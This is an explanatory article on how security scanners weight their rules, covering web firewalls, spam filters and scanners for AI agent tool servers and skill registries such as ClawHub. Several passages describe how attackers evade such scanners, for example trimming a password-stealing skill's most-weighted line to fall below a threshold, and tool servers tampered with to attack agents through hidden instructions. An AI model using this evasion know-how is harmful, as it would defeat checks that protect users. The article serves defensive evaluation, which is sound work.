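*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules for SQL injection but learned their weights from data. The researchers collected 25,000 harmless requests based on real traffic and 25,000 attacks from public datasets and a security testing tool. They trained their models on 40,000 examples and tested them on the other 10,000. The models' only input was which rules had fired.

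Two of the models, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), give each rule a weight and add up the weights, as the firewall does. The third, a random forest, combines many decision trees and can account for which rules fire together. The table shows the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to block 1% of harmless requests.

| Paranoia level | Active rules | Hand-set points | Logistic regression | Random forest |
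|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% | 99.41% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |

Adding rules made the firewall worse when the points were set by hand. Each new rule adds at least 2 points to every harmless request it matches, even if the rule is only weak evidence of an attack. The threshold then has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and attacks that match few rules get through. The learned models could give weak rules little weight and still use the better ones.

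At level 1, learning made no difference. The remaining 7.5% of attacks probably triggered none of the 20 rules, or only rules that harmless requests also trigger, and no choice of weights can fix that.

The improvement of more than 45% that Scano and colleagues report is relative and applies to level 4, where the hand-set points did badly. The best model caught 7 percentage points more attacks than the default level did, which is still a large gain because the share of missed attacks fell from 7.5% to about 0.6%. But a false positive rate of 1% may be too high for a busy website. If the site received a million harmless requests a day, the firewall would block 10,000 of them.

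One version of logistic regression, penalized for using many rules, gave 18 rules a weight of zero without losing accuracy. Some of these rules may duplicate others, but some may detect attacks that were missing from the data. Other rules got negative weights, so triggering them makes a request look safer.

### Counting the hits an attacker must remove

Nobody had adapted the attacks in this test to the learned weights. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) explains why such tests can be misleading. The attacks in a test set may not have been designed to evade any filter, and any that were targeted the filters in use at the time. Once a new filter is running, attackers can look for the signals it depends on and drop the ones they can most easily do without.

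The Core Rule Set and SkillSpector are both public, so an attacker can test attacks on them in private. Keeping the weights secret would give only limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek study attackers who start without full knowledge of a filter and reverse-engineer it.

A simple measure of an item's robustness is the smallest number of hits it must lose for its score to fall below the threshold. Removing hits in order, from most points to fewest, gives this number. Suppose the threshold is 51 and an item has hits worth 50, 10, 10 and 10 points. It scores 80, but losing the largest hit leaves 30, so its robustness is 1. An item with four hits of 20 points also scores 80. Losing one hit leaves 60 and losing two leaves 40, so its robustness is 2.

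A high score can therefore be easy to lower. SkillSpector gave the test skill chef-assistant 93 points, but 47.5 of them came from the line about cyanide. An attacker who only wants passwords could leave that line out. The skill would then score 46, which means "caution", and its script would still steal passwords.

The threshold matters as much as the weights. An SQL injection with nine critical hits scores 45 under the Core Rule Set. The attacker must remove all nine hits to get past the default threshold of 5, but only two to get past Cloudflare's default of 40. The lower threshold also produces more false positives.

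Counting hits can overstate the attacker's work, because one edit may remove several hits on the same line. It also treats all hits as equally hard to remove, whereas Lowd and Meek give each feature its own penalty and add up the penalties for the changes. In the first section, adding version numbers to a list of packages was enough to change the verdict on the invented skill. That edit takes a minute and leaves the script unchanged.

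A developer can apply the measure to a whole test set by calculating recall with each malicious item's largest hit removed, then its two largest, and so on. If recall falls sharply after one hit is removed, the scanner depends too much on single rules.

### More even weights

Learning algorithms give the largest weights to the features that best separate the training examples, and spammers can often guess which features those are. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) therefore proposed spreading the weight more evenly, so that a spammer has to change more of a message. One of their methods trains several models, each on a random selection of the features, and averages the weights. A very strong feature is missing from some of the models, which then have to rely on weaker ones.

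Biggio and colleagues tested this idea on SpamAssassin 3.2.5, using 549 of its rules and a public collection of email from 2007. They trained on 20,000 messages and tested on the next 20,000. To measure evenness, they used:

E = 2 ÷ (n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

Here n is the number of rules, and F(k) is the share of the total weight that belongs to the k largest weights, ignoring minus signs. E is 0 if one rule has all the weight and 1 if all rules have equal weight. In the example above, E is 0.5 for weights of 50, 10, 10 and 10, and 1 for four weights of 20.

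The table shows evenness along with average recall at false positive rates from 0 to 10%, before any attack.

| Weights | Average recall | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's defaults | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | 98.4% | 0.20 |
| Average of 20 logistic regressions, each using 30% of the rules | 97.7% | 0.29 |
| SVM | 98.3% | 0.15 |
| Average of 20 SVMs, each using 30% of the rules | 96.8% | 0.43 |

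Averaging lowered recall by 0.7 percentage points for logistic regression and 1.5 for the SVM. SpamAssassin's own weights were the most even, probably partly because fitted rules are capped at 5 points. They caught 1 percentage point less spam than logistic regression, but evenness may not explain the whole difference, because the learned weights were trained on mail from the same collection as the test mail.

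The team then simulated spammers who knew every weight and changed the features that lowered the score most. SpamAssassin's default weights held up much better than the single logistic regression or SVM. The averaged models also did better than the single ones in most cases, and against strong attacks they matched or sometimes beat the defaults.

The advantage depended on what the spammer knew. Against spammers with only a rough idea of the weights, the single models were about as robust as the defaults, and against random changes they were more robust. In a separate test on a word-based filter, a spammer who knew the weights could reduce the average recall of logistic regression from 99% to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message. A spammer with rough knowledge of the weights had to change more than 60 words for the same effect, and one with no knowledge had to change more than 400.

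More even weights don't always reduce accuracy. In the word filter, training several models on random samples of the messages and averaging them made the weights more even and slightly improved recall. In SpamAssassin, evening out the weights reduces accuracy because it takes weight away from nine rules that are far more informative than the rest. Those rules are based on the result of SpamAssassin's own word filter.

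### Training on rewritten attacks

*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) tested the Core Rule Set against attacks adapted to its weights. A program made random changes to an SQL injection without altering what it did, and kept the changes that lowered the firewall's score. It could query the firewall up to 2,000 times. The team ran it separately against each set of weights, so every model was tested on attacks designed to evade it.

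They tried two defences. The first was to add rewritten attacks to the training data, still labelled as malicious, and learn the weights again. The second was to limit the size of each weight. If an attacker can switch any λ rules on or off, the score can fall by at most λ times the largest weight. Training can therefore minimise:

errors on the training data + λ × largest weight

In practice, the team capped the weights at a fixed value, which has the same effect. This is a more formal version of Kolcz and Teo's idea, because it protects against the loss of the largest hits.

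The table shows the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. One dataset consists of database queries written by programs, and the other is based on the web traffic from the earlier study. All rows except the first use the level 4 rules.

| Weights | Generated queries, original | Generated queries, rewritten | Web traffic, original | Web traffic, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, level 1 | 63.9% | 34.3% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
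| Hand-set, level 4 | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| SVM | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| SVM with limited weights | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| SVM trained on rewritten attacks | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| SVM with both defences | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The ordinary SVM missed 0.6% of the original web attacks and 30% of those adapted to its weights. The hand-set points were no safer, even though nobody had fitted them to this data.

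Training on rewritten attacks recovered most of the loss. The SVM then did 1.5 percentage points worse on the original generated queries and almost no worse on the web traffic. Floris and colleagues describe their best model as 85% more robust than ModSecurity, which is a relative improvement. The model, a random forest, caught 84.9% of the rewritten generated queries, while ModSecurity's hand-set points at level 2 caught 45.9%, a difference of 39 percentage points.

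Limiting the weights worked very well on web traffic, even without rewritten attacks in the training data. On the generated queries, it raised detection of rewritten attacks from 59.9% to 76.7% at level 2 but made the SVM slightly less robust at level 4. The theory assumes that an attacker can switch each rule on or off independently, but a real rewrite often affects several rules at once.

In the generated queries, rewriting the attacks made more than a third of the rules fire less often, left some unaffected, and set off some that the original attacks never did. The ordinary SVM had put most of its weight on rules that the rewriting could evade. The retrained SVM moved weight to the other rules but still gave some rules negative weights, which attackers can exploit and which SpamAssassin's developers forbid for spam rules.

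The same program produced the rewritten attacks for training and testing, so the results don't show how well the retrained weights would work against attacks rewritten in a different way.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

Better weights can't help if the rules check the wrong data. Tool servers let AI agents search files, query databases and use other functions, and each server sends the agent a list of its tools with descriptions. Cisco's mcp-scanner checks these lists for signs of an attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran version 4.8.1 offline on the tool lists from 1,871 recorded agent sessions, using the scanner's text patterns but no language model. In 731 of the sessions, a server that the researchers had tampered with carried out an attack.

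The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so a flag gave almost no evidence of whether an attack had taken place. About 38% of the flagged sessions were malicious, compared with 39% of all sessions.

Some attacks put instructions in a tool's description, but the scanner looks for particular phrases and missed other wordings. More importantly, 52 of the 82 malicious server versions changed the server's behavior without changing its tool list. A scanner that reads only the list must give these versions the same verdict as the original, whatever its rules or weights.

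The way the researchers labelled sessions also made the scanner look worse. If a server had been tampered with but the agent never used the affected tool, they counted the session as not malicious, so a correct warning about that server was a false positive. The test shows that the scanner can't predict which sessions will contain an attack, but the scanner may be somewhat better at detecting tampered servers.

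The same study tested Falco, an open-source program that watches what software does while it runs, such as opening files and starting other programs. At least one of its default rules fired in every session, so it caught every attack and had a false positive rate of 100%. Unlike the mcp-scanner, which missed most attacks because its evidence was too narrow, Falco flagged an agent's normal work as suspicious. Its rules were written for servers, where starting a command shell or creating a hidden temporary file is unusual. The agent software did both in nearly every session.

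Counting how many different Falco rules fired was hardly better, with an AUC of 0.57. A few rules did help distinguish malicious sessions from benign ones, but the count weighted every rule equally. The rule for connections to unusual network ports fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones, a ratio of 2.9 or about 4.6 decibans. The rule for command shells fired in 99.2% of malicious sessions and 99.3% of benign ones, so its weight should be practically zero.

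King and colleagues also trained their own detectors on these recordings. One that combined system activity with the agent's transcript caught 92.2% of the attacks in the tool-server sessions, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. The sessions clearly contained useful evidence, but the detector had trained on the same kinds of attack. Another detector, a small language model that read summaries of system activity, had an AUC of 0.92 on kinds of attack it hadn't seen. When the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names in both training and testing, its AUC fell to 0.76. Much of its accuracy depended on details that an attacker can easily change.

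## ClawHub: three scanners on one registry, and a human audit

King and colleagues knew which sessions contained an attack because they had staged the attacks themselves. Nobody has a complete record of which skills are malicious on ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. ClawHub listed 65,175 skills on 22 June 2026, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment, according to *After the Party*, so for most skills the scan results are the only outside assessment a user can see.

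ClawHub first scanned skills with VirusTotal. OpenClaw explained at the time that ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. By the end of May, ClawHub used three scanners. VirusTotal runs its antivirus engines on a skill's files. A static analyser searches the code and text for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and declared permissions, partly with a language model.

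A fourth system, ClawScan, gives the results of all three to another language model, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. This model gives the final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings appear on the skill's page as advice and don't block the skill (OpenClaw).

### How much the scanners disagreed

Koc, Paz and four colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills from 31 May. Two of the six work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, static analysis 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468.

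SkillSpector's many flags help explain the 81.9%. The other two scanners flag too few skills to match most of them, and SkillSpector accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. If each scanner had flagged its actual share of skills independently of the others, 87% of the flagged skills would have had a single flag, and about 167 skills would have had all three.

To allow for chance, Koc and colleagues calculated Cohen's *kappa* for each pair of scanners:

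kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Static analysis and SkillSpector gave the same answer, flagged or not flagged, for 55.1% of skills. Two unrelated scanners with these flag rates would agree on 51.1%, so kappa is 0.040 ÷ 0.489, or 0.082, the highest of the three values.

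However, two scanners with such different flag rates can't have a high kappa. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, kappa would have been only 0.14. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 47% of the rest, so the two scanners' results are clearly related. The low kappa for VirusTotal and static analysis, 0.054, is better evidence of disagreement. Their flag rates are similar enough to allow a kappa as high as 0.91, but they had only 586 flagged skills in common, and chance alone would produce about 344.

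### What the verdicts add

The table shows the share of skills each scanner flagged, grouped by ClawScan's final verdict.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.14 for a malicious verdict, so a flag lowers the odds of that verdict. Koc and colleagues attribute this to malware in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan and SkillSpector doesn't fully observe.

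This may not be the whole explanation, because SkillSpector also has rules for scripts. It reported no issues for 192 of the malicious skills, but an average of 1.9 for clean skills. Koc and colleagues counted a missing or failed scan as "not flagged", and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills. All 192 could be among those, but the published figures don't show how many are. If most are, the 6.8% is a poor measure of what SkillSpector can detect.

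"Malicious" also covers more than malware. For 50 of the 206 skills, no scanner raised a flag, and ClawScan relied on other information about them. One skill with a malicious verdict automates a web browser and advertises ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It may not harm the person who installs it, but a registry can still refuse to distribute it.

SkillSpector's score separates the two large groups, averaging 22.1 for clean skills and 59.3 for suspicious ones. Yet some clean skills scored 100, the maximum. One of them copies meeting notes to the user's computer, using the access of an app the user is already logged in to. Another handles health data from a fitness tracker. Both skills work as described, and Koc and colleagues consider both the clean verdict and the strong warning correct, since the warning describes what the user is agreeing to.

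High scores were no better a guide to malicious skills in ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*. The test ran eight scanners without language models, gave each finding 1 to 4 points for severity, and selected the five highest-scoring skills for each scanner. AI agents reviewed the 40 results and judged none malicious. Twelve were security tools, the same kind of skill that scored highest in *SkillsMetric*. The highest score, 12,946, came from 3,255 findings in one skill, an average of almost 4 points each, so the scanner must have rated nearly every finding as critical.

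The verdicts also allow weights for SkillSpector's finding categories to be estimated instead of set by hand. The table uses the counts from Koc and colleagues.

| Category | Share of clean skills | Share of suspicious skills | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous code execution | 0.7% | 5.2% | 7.2 |
| Tool poisoning | 3.9% | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Excessive or undeclared permissions | 11.0% | 19.8% | 1.8 |
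| Data exfiltration | 2.9% | 3.9% | 1.4 |

Dangerous code execution would be worth 8.6 decibans and data exfiltration only 1.3. Koc and colleagues describe data exfiltration as slightly more common among clean skills, but the count is higher there (1,196 against 996) only because there are more clean skills. It is probably such weak evidence because, as they say, many legitimate skills openly send data somewhere, such as an email summariser that posts to a chat channel.

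### A judge that has read the scanners' reports

These weights are only as reliable as the verdicts. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, which Koc and colleagues call *silver* labels, meaning labels from an automated system used in place of human judgement. More importantly, GPT-5.5's input included SkillSpector's findings when it produced those verdicts.

In an invented example, a scanner flags half of all skills at random. The judge relies partly on these flags and calls 60% of the flagged skills suspicious, but only 20% of the others. The scanner then appears to catch 75% of suspicious skills while flagging only 33% of clean ones, even though its flags contain no information.

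SkillSpector's actual figures are almost the same, at 75.3% and 32.7%. Of the skills that SkillSpector had flagged, ClawScan called 58% suspicious, compared with 18% of the others. SkillSpector's flags are surely not random, but these figures can't show how much of the agreement comes from real problems and how much from the judge's reliance on SkillSpector's findings. Running the judge again without those findings would help separate the two.

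Koc and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and note that SkillSpector and ClawScan, which both use language models, may share biases. They argue that the circularity doesn't inflate disagreement among the scanners, their main subject. This is a good defence of the kappa values, which don't use the verdicts, but not of the results grouped by verdict.

### Two people check 180 skills

*After the Party* avoids this problem by using human labels. Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled 180 skills without seeing any scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a flag and 111 did not.

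The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276. The researchers kept a skill only if its current version matched, file by file, an archived copy from 20 March, so that the annotators and the scanners would have judged the same content. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the 276. The researchers sampled 80 of these and 100 of the other 154, and weighted the results to represent the whole pool. The table gives percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets. Specificity is the share of skills not worth flagging that the scanner did not flag.

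| Scanner | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06 (52.86–70.17) | 81.28 (76.07–86.71) | 67.40 (56.14–78.15) | 3.3 |
| Static analysis | 21.67 (16.53–27.27) | 95.38 (91.97–98.55) | 74.84 (57.25–91.94) | 4.7 |
| VirusTotal | 25.11 (19.44–31.08) | 84.54 (80.95–87.72) | 50.74 (38.92–62.55) | 1.6 |

Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators' labels imply that 24.16% were worth a flag.

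"Worth a flag" is much broader than "malicious". The annotators flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, for example about privacy or money. They did not flag a skill just for being able to do something sensitive if it disclosed this and had adequate safeguards. The rates in the table imply that about 39% of the pool deserved a flag. If only 0.3% of skills are malicious, as ClawScan's verdicts suggest, a pool of 276 would contain about one. VirusTotal's recall of 25% is therefore the share of flag-worthy skills it caught, not its detection rate for malware, which the audit has too few malicious skills to measure.

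If a registry warned about every skill flagged by at least one scanner, the published rates imply that recall would be about 65%, only 4 percentage points higher than for the language-model scanner alone. The false positive rate would rise from 19% to 31%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.3 to 2.1. Passing all three scanners was no more reassuring than passing the language-model scanner alone. About 24% of the skills that passed all three were worth a flag, compared with 23% of those that passed the language-model scanner.

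One possible reason is that the language-model scanner's input already included the other scanners' results. *After the Party* doesn't name this scanner, but the scanner flagged about 35% of the registry in June, which is closer to ClawScan's 38% in May than to SkillSpector's 49%. If it was ClawScan, its verdict already took the VirusTotal and static analysis reports into account, so counting their flags again would add little.

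### Why the error rates don't fit the registry

If the audit's error rates held for all of ClawHub, the Rogan–Gladen formula from the section on intrusion detection should give roughly the same share of skills worth a flag for all three scanners. The pool flag rates in the table below follow from the audit's results. The registry flag rates come from *After the Party*, except the one for static analysis, which comes from Koc and colleagues.

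| Scanner | Flagged in the pool | Flagged in the registry | Estimated share of the registry worth a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 35% | 35% | 39% |
| Static analysis | 11% | 6.6% | 11% |
| VirusTotal | 19% | 7.7% | −81% |

The estimate for VirusTotal is impossible. In the audit, VirusTotal flagged 25.1% of the skills worth a flag and 15.5% of the others. At those rates it would flag between 15.5% and 25.1% of any registry, but it flagged only 7.7% of ClawHub. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because even the highest specificity in its interval, 87.72%, means a false positive rate of 12.3%, which is still above 7.7%.

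The gap between the other two estimates is less conclusive. Varying each scanner's specificity within its interval gives a range from below zero to 25% for static analysis and from 31% to 46% for the language-model scanner. Allowing for errors in recall as well would bring the two ranges closer together. But the VirusTotal result alone shows that the audit's error rates can't all hold for the registry, and plausibility is not a good enough reason to trust the 39%.

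The researchers' selection criteria made the pool unusual, at least in how often VirusTotal flagged its skills. A skill qualified only if it was in the archive in March and hadn't changed by June. This excluded every skill newer than the archive, which was slightly more than half of those listed in June. VirusTotal flagged 19% of the pool but only 7.7% of the registry. *After the Party* states that its rates describe only the 276 skills.

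VirusTotal's results had also changed since March. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result. By the end of May, the figure was 8.0%. Some of the older skills in the pool may have kept flags from the earlier period, although neither study tested this. The difference could also come from new skills, new engines or a change in how ClawHub interpreted the results. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured in March would have been of little use by June.

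### The same scanners on different registries

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three registries: ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. The registries' own scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Each registry used different scanners, so these figures don't show which registry is safest. The team therefore ran the same two scanners on ClawHub and Skills.sh, one from Cisco and one of their own based on GPT-5.3.

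| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |

Using the same scanner makes the registries look much more alike. Cisco's scanner flagged 1.2 times as many skills on ClawHub as on Skills.sh, and the GPT-5.3 scanner 1.4 times as many. The choice of scanner mattered more than the registry. On Skills.sh, the GPT-5.3 scanner flagged seven times as many skills as Socket did. Scripts may explain part of the remaining difference between the registries, since 44% of ClawHub's skills contained them, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere.

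Five scanners all checked 27,111 of the skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 skills were flagged by all five. So scanner disagreement is not limited to ClawHub or its three scanners.

Holzbauer and colleagues then asked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious next to the software projects they came from. A skill that starts programs and reads access keys may look dangerous alone but normal in a project for managing servers. They began with 8,153 pairs of a skill and its GitHub repository in which the Cisco and GPT-5.3 scanners had both found serious problems. They sampled 3,000 pairs at random and could download 2,887. A language model compared each skill with its repository's introduction and up to three of its files, and the team also scored the repository's age, size, activity and popularity. Only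 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't mean that 99.5% of them were. To remain suspicious, a skill had to match its repository, and the repository had to look suspicious without being a security tool, so a malicious skill hidden in an honest project would not qualify. The team acknowledges that attackers can also write a convincing introduction and some harmless code. Two researchers manually checked 18 repositories and found all of them benign, but with such a small sample, the true share of malicious ones could still be as high as about 18%.

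The result also doesn't apply directly to ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub's skills out of this step because ClawHub hosts them itself, without linking to a repository. A registry with such links could add the check cheaply, since it cost about one cent per skill.

### One badge or separate results

The practical argument for a single verdict is that showing every flag as a warning would put warnings on more than half of the registry, since at least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills in the data from Koc and colleagues. Most users can't tell whether a warning about permissions matters more than one antivirus detection. OpenClaw argues that a language-model judge is needed to distinguish skills with broad powers from malicious ones. Its example is a skill that had 173 SkillSpector findings but was rated suspicious, not malicious, by ClawScan.

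There is less evidence that the combined verdict is more accurate. The study by Koc and colleagues didn't test whether several scanners with a judge work better than any single scanner, although OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for the judging software, cites it for that finding. The study's labels are the judge's own verdicts, so the judge can't be wrong when measured against them.

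OpenClaw tests proposed changes to ClawScan on labelled skills from a fixed part of a public benchmark. According to the *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, this part has 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal skills. On this mix, a change that catches three more malicious skills and wrongly flags one more normal skill looks like an improvement. At the same rates on ClawHub as it was in May, the change would catch about two more malicious skills and wrongly flag about 400 more skills.

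*After the Party* recommends showing each scanner's version, scope and failed checks instead of combining them in one authoritative badge. Separate results let a user see that a "clean" label from VirusTotal covers known malware, not what the skill might do with an email account. They also make it possible to measure each scanner's errors, which a merged verdict hides. However, neither ClawHub study tested whether users understand separate results or make better choices with them.

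The two approaches are compatible if the registry first decides what each label should mean. Blocking a skill requires strong evidence of malice, so a SkillSpector warning about broad permissions should count little towards that decision. But the same warning is useful to someone deciding whether to give the skill access to a bank account. Combining evidence of malice and evidence of broad permissions in one score would confuse likelihood with harm, the problem described in the first section.

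By November 2026, ClawHub partly separated suspicion of malice from a skill's power by showing two labels. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the "audit status", from "pass" to "malicious", is a guide to how users should react, while the "risk level" is a measure of how much power a skill has when used as intended. Signs of malice can also raise the risk level, but a skill that manages a user's publishing account can now have a medium risk level without anyone suspecting its author.

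The scanners have changed too. In July, OpenClaw still displayed VirusTotal's results but treated them only as background information. By November, the audit page listed SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's own analysis, but not VirusTotal, which may still run in the background. In May, VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the skills with a malicious verdict, far more than either of the other scanners. Neither study's figures cover the new combination.

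The new labels also handle missing results better than a sum of points does, because "pending" and "error" are separate from "pass" and an unfinished audit no longer looks like a clean one. AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect compiled Python files, so OpenClaw rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes this. This inconveniences honest developers, but attackers do use such gaps. Unit 42 found a malicious skill on ClawHub that was too large for the scanners to check.

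## Testing a score with few labels

The human audit of 180 ClawHub skills produced error rates that didn't fit the rest of the registry, because the skills came from an unusual pool. A small team can avoid this problem by sampling its own registry. This section uses an invented example in which a team runs a hand-weighted scanner on 60,000 skills and has time to label about 400. The scanner has SkillSpector's four score ranges and flags the 15,000 skills that score above 50.

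### Do the weights matter?

Before labelling anything, the team can check how much the verdicts depend on the weights, which may be less than one would expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few measurements. These included regression, which finds the weights that best fit known cases, as well as equal weights and 10,000 sets of random weights for each study. The random weights always had the right sign, so a measurement that should raise the prediction did raise it.

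The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect. The regression column gives the correlation on cases that were not used to fit the weights.

| Outcome | Cases | Measurements | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
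| Later faculty ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat regression on both groups of students, and even random weights beat the human judges. One reason is that quite different weights often produce similar scores. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Another reason is that regression on a small sample also fits chance patterns. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per measurement to do better than equal weights. The psychiatric study, where regression won, had 78 cases per measurement. The firewall study in which learned weights did well had more than 600 examples per rule.

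By that estimate, fitting weights for SkillSpector's 68 patterns would take 1,000 to 1,400 labelled skills. The real number is probably higher, because malicious skills are rare. A common rule of thumb is to have ten cases of the rarer class per weight, which would mean 680 malicious skills.

Equal weights require every rule to match malicious skills more often than benign ones, and some rules don't. In the test on 140 skills, YARA's rules matched benign skills more often. Dawes put all measurements on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. For rules that either fire or don't, this gives a rule that fires on 1% of skills about four times as many points as one that fires on 25%, so "one point per hit" isn't quite the same method. Equal weights also don't correct for overlapping rules or stop attackers from adapting to the formula.

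To test its own weights, the team can do something similar to Dawes's random weighting:

1. Save a list of the rules that fired on each skill.
2. Multiply each weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.
3. Recalculate all the scores, and move the threshold so that the scanner still flags 15,000 skills.
4. Count the skills whose verdict changed, and repeat the process 1,000 times.

This test needs no labels or new scans. Only the weights change, while the skills stay the same, unlike when counting the hits an attacker must remove. Suppose that in a typical round 450 skills lose their flag and 450 others gain one. That is 3% of the flagged skills, so arguing over whether a high finding deserves 25 points or 20 is probably a waste of time. If 6,000 skills changed places, the weights would matter a lot, and the team should label some of those skills first.

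Stable verdicts can still miss attacks that no rule detects.

### Labels from every score band

The team next draws 100 skills at random from each of the four score bands. It mixes them and hides the scores so a high score can't influence the reviewers.

| Score | Skills | Labelled | Found malicious | Estimated malicious in the band | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 30,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0–900 |
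| 21–50 | 15,000 | 100 | 1 | 150 | 4–820 |
| 51–80 | 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 400 | 110–990 |
| 81–100 | 5,000 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 630–1,460 |

Each labelled skill in the lowest band represents 300 skills, and each one in the highest band represents 50. The estimated total is 1,550 malicious skills, of which 1,400 score above 50. Recall is 1,400 ÷ 1,550, or 90%. If the team had ignored the band sizes, it would have calculated recall as 24 ÷ 25, or 96%. Precision is 1,400 ÷ 15,000, or 9%.

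A simple random sample of 400 would have contained about 10 malicious skills instead of 25. Sampling by band finds more of them because it takes a larger share of the high-scoring skills.

The labels can also be used to estimate how the unstable verdicts affect recall. If the 450 skills that lose their flag are typical of the 51–80 band, about 18 of them are malicious. If the skills that gain a flag are typical of the band below, 4 or 5 of them are malicious. The new weights would then miss about 13 more malicious skills overall, which lowers recall by less than one percentage point.

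The lowest band is a much bigger worry because it holds half the registry, and finding no problems in 100 of its skills doesn't show that the band has none.

### The rule of three

If a share p of the band is malicious, the chance that n random skills include no malicious ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

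p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might conclude that their risk was zero. They state it for samples of more than 30.

For the lowest band, the limit is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, which is 900 skills. If the band did contain 900 malicious skills, the registry would have 2,450 in total and recall would be 1,400 ÷ 2,450, or 57%. Another 300 labels from this band, with none malicious, would reduce the limit to 225 skills and raise the lowest plausible recall to 79%. Raising it to 85% would take about 930 labels from the band in total, all clean. These figures treat the other three bands' estimates as exact.

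Combining the worst case for every band would put recall at 30%, which is too pessimistic because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the worst direction at once. The chance of that is less than one in a million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine such limits.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information and the full range of uncertainty, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". To do this, the team starts with an assumption about the rate and updates it with the labels. The choice of assumption matters when none of the labelled skills is malicious. If the team assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, its best estimate for the lowest band is 1 in 102, or about 290 malicious skills. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice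 when nothing is known about the rate, gives about 150. If earlier evidence suggests a rate of 1 in 300 and the team gives it the same weight as 300 labels, the estimate is 75.

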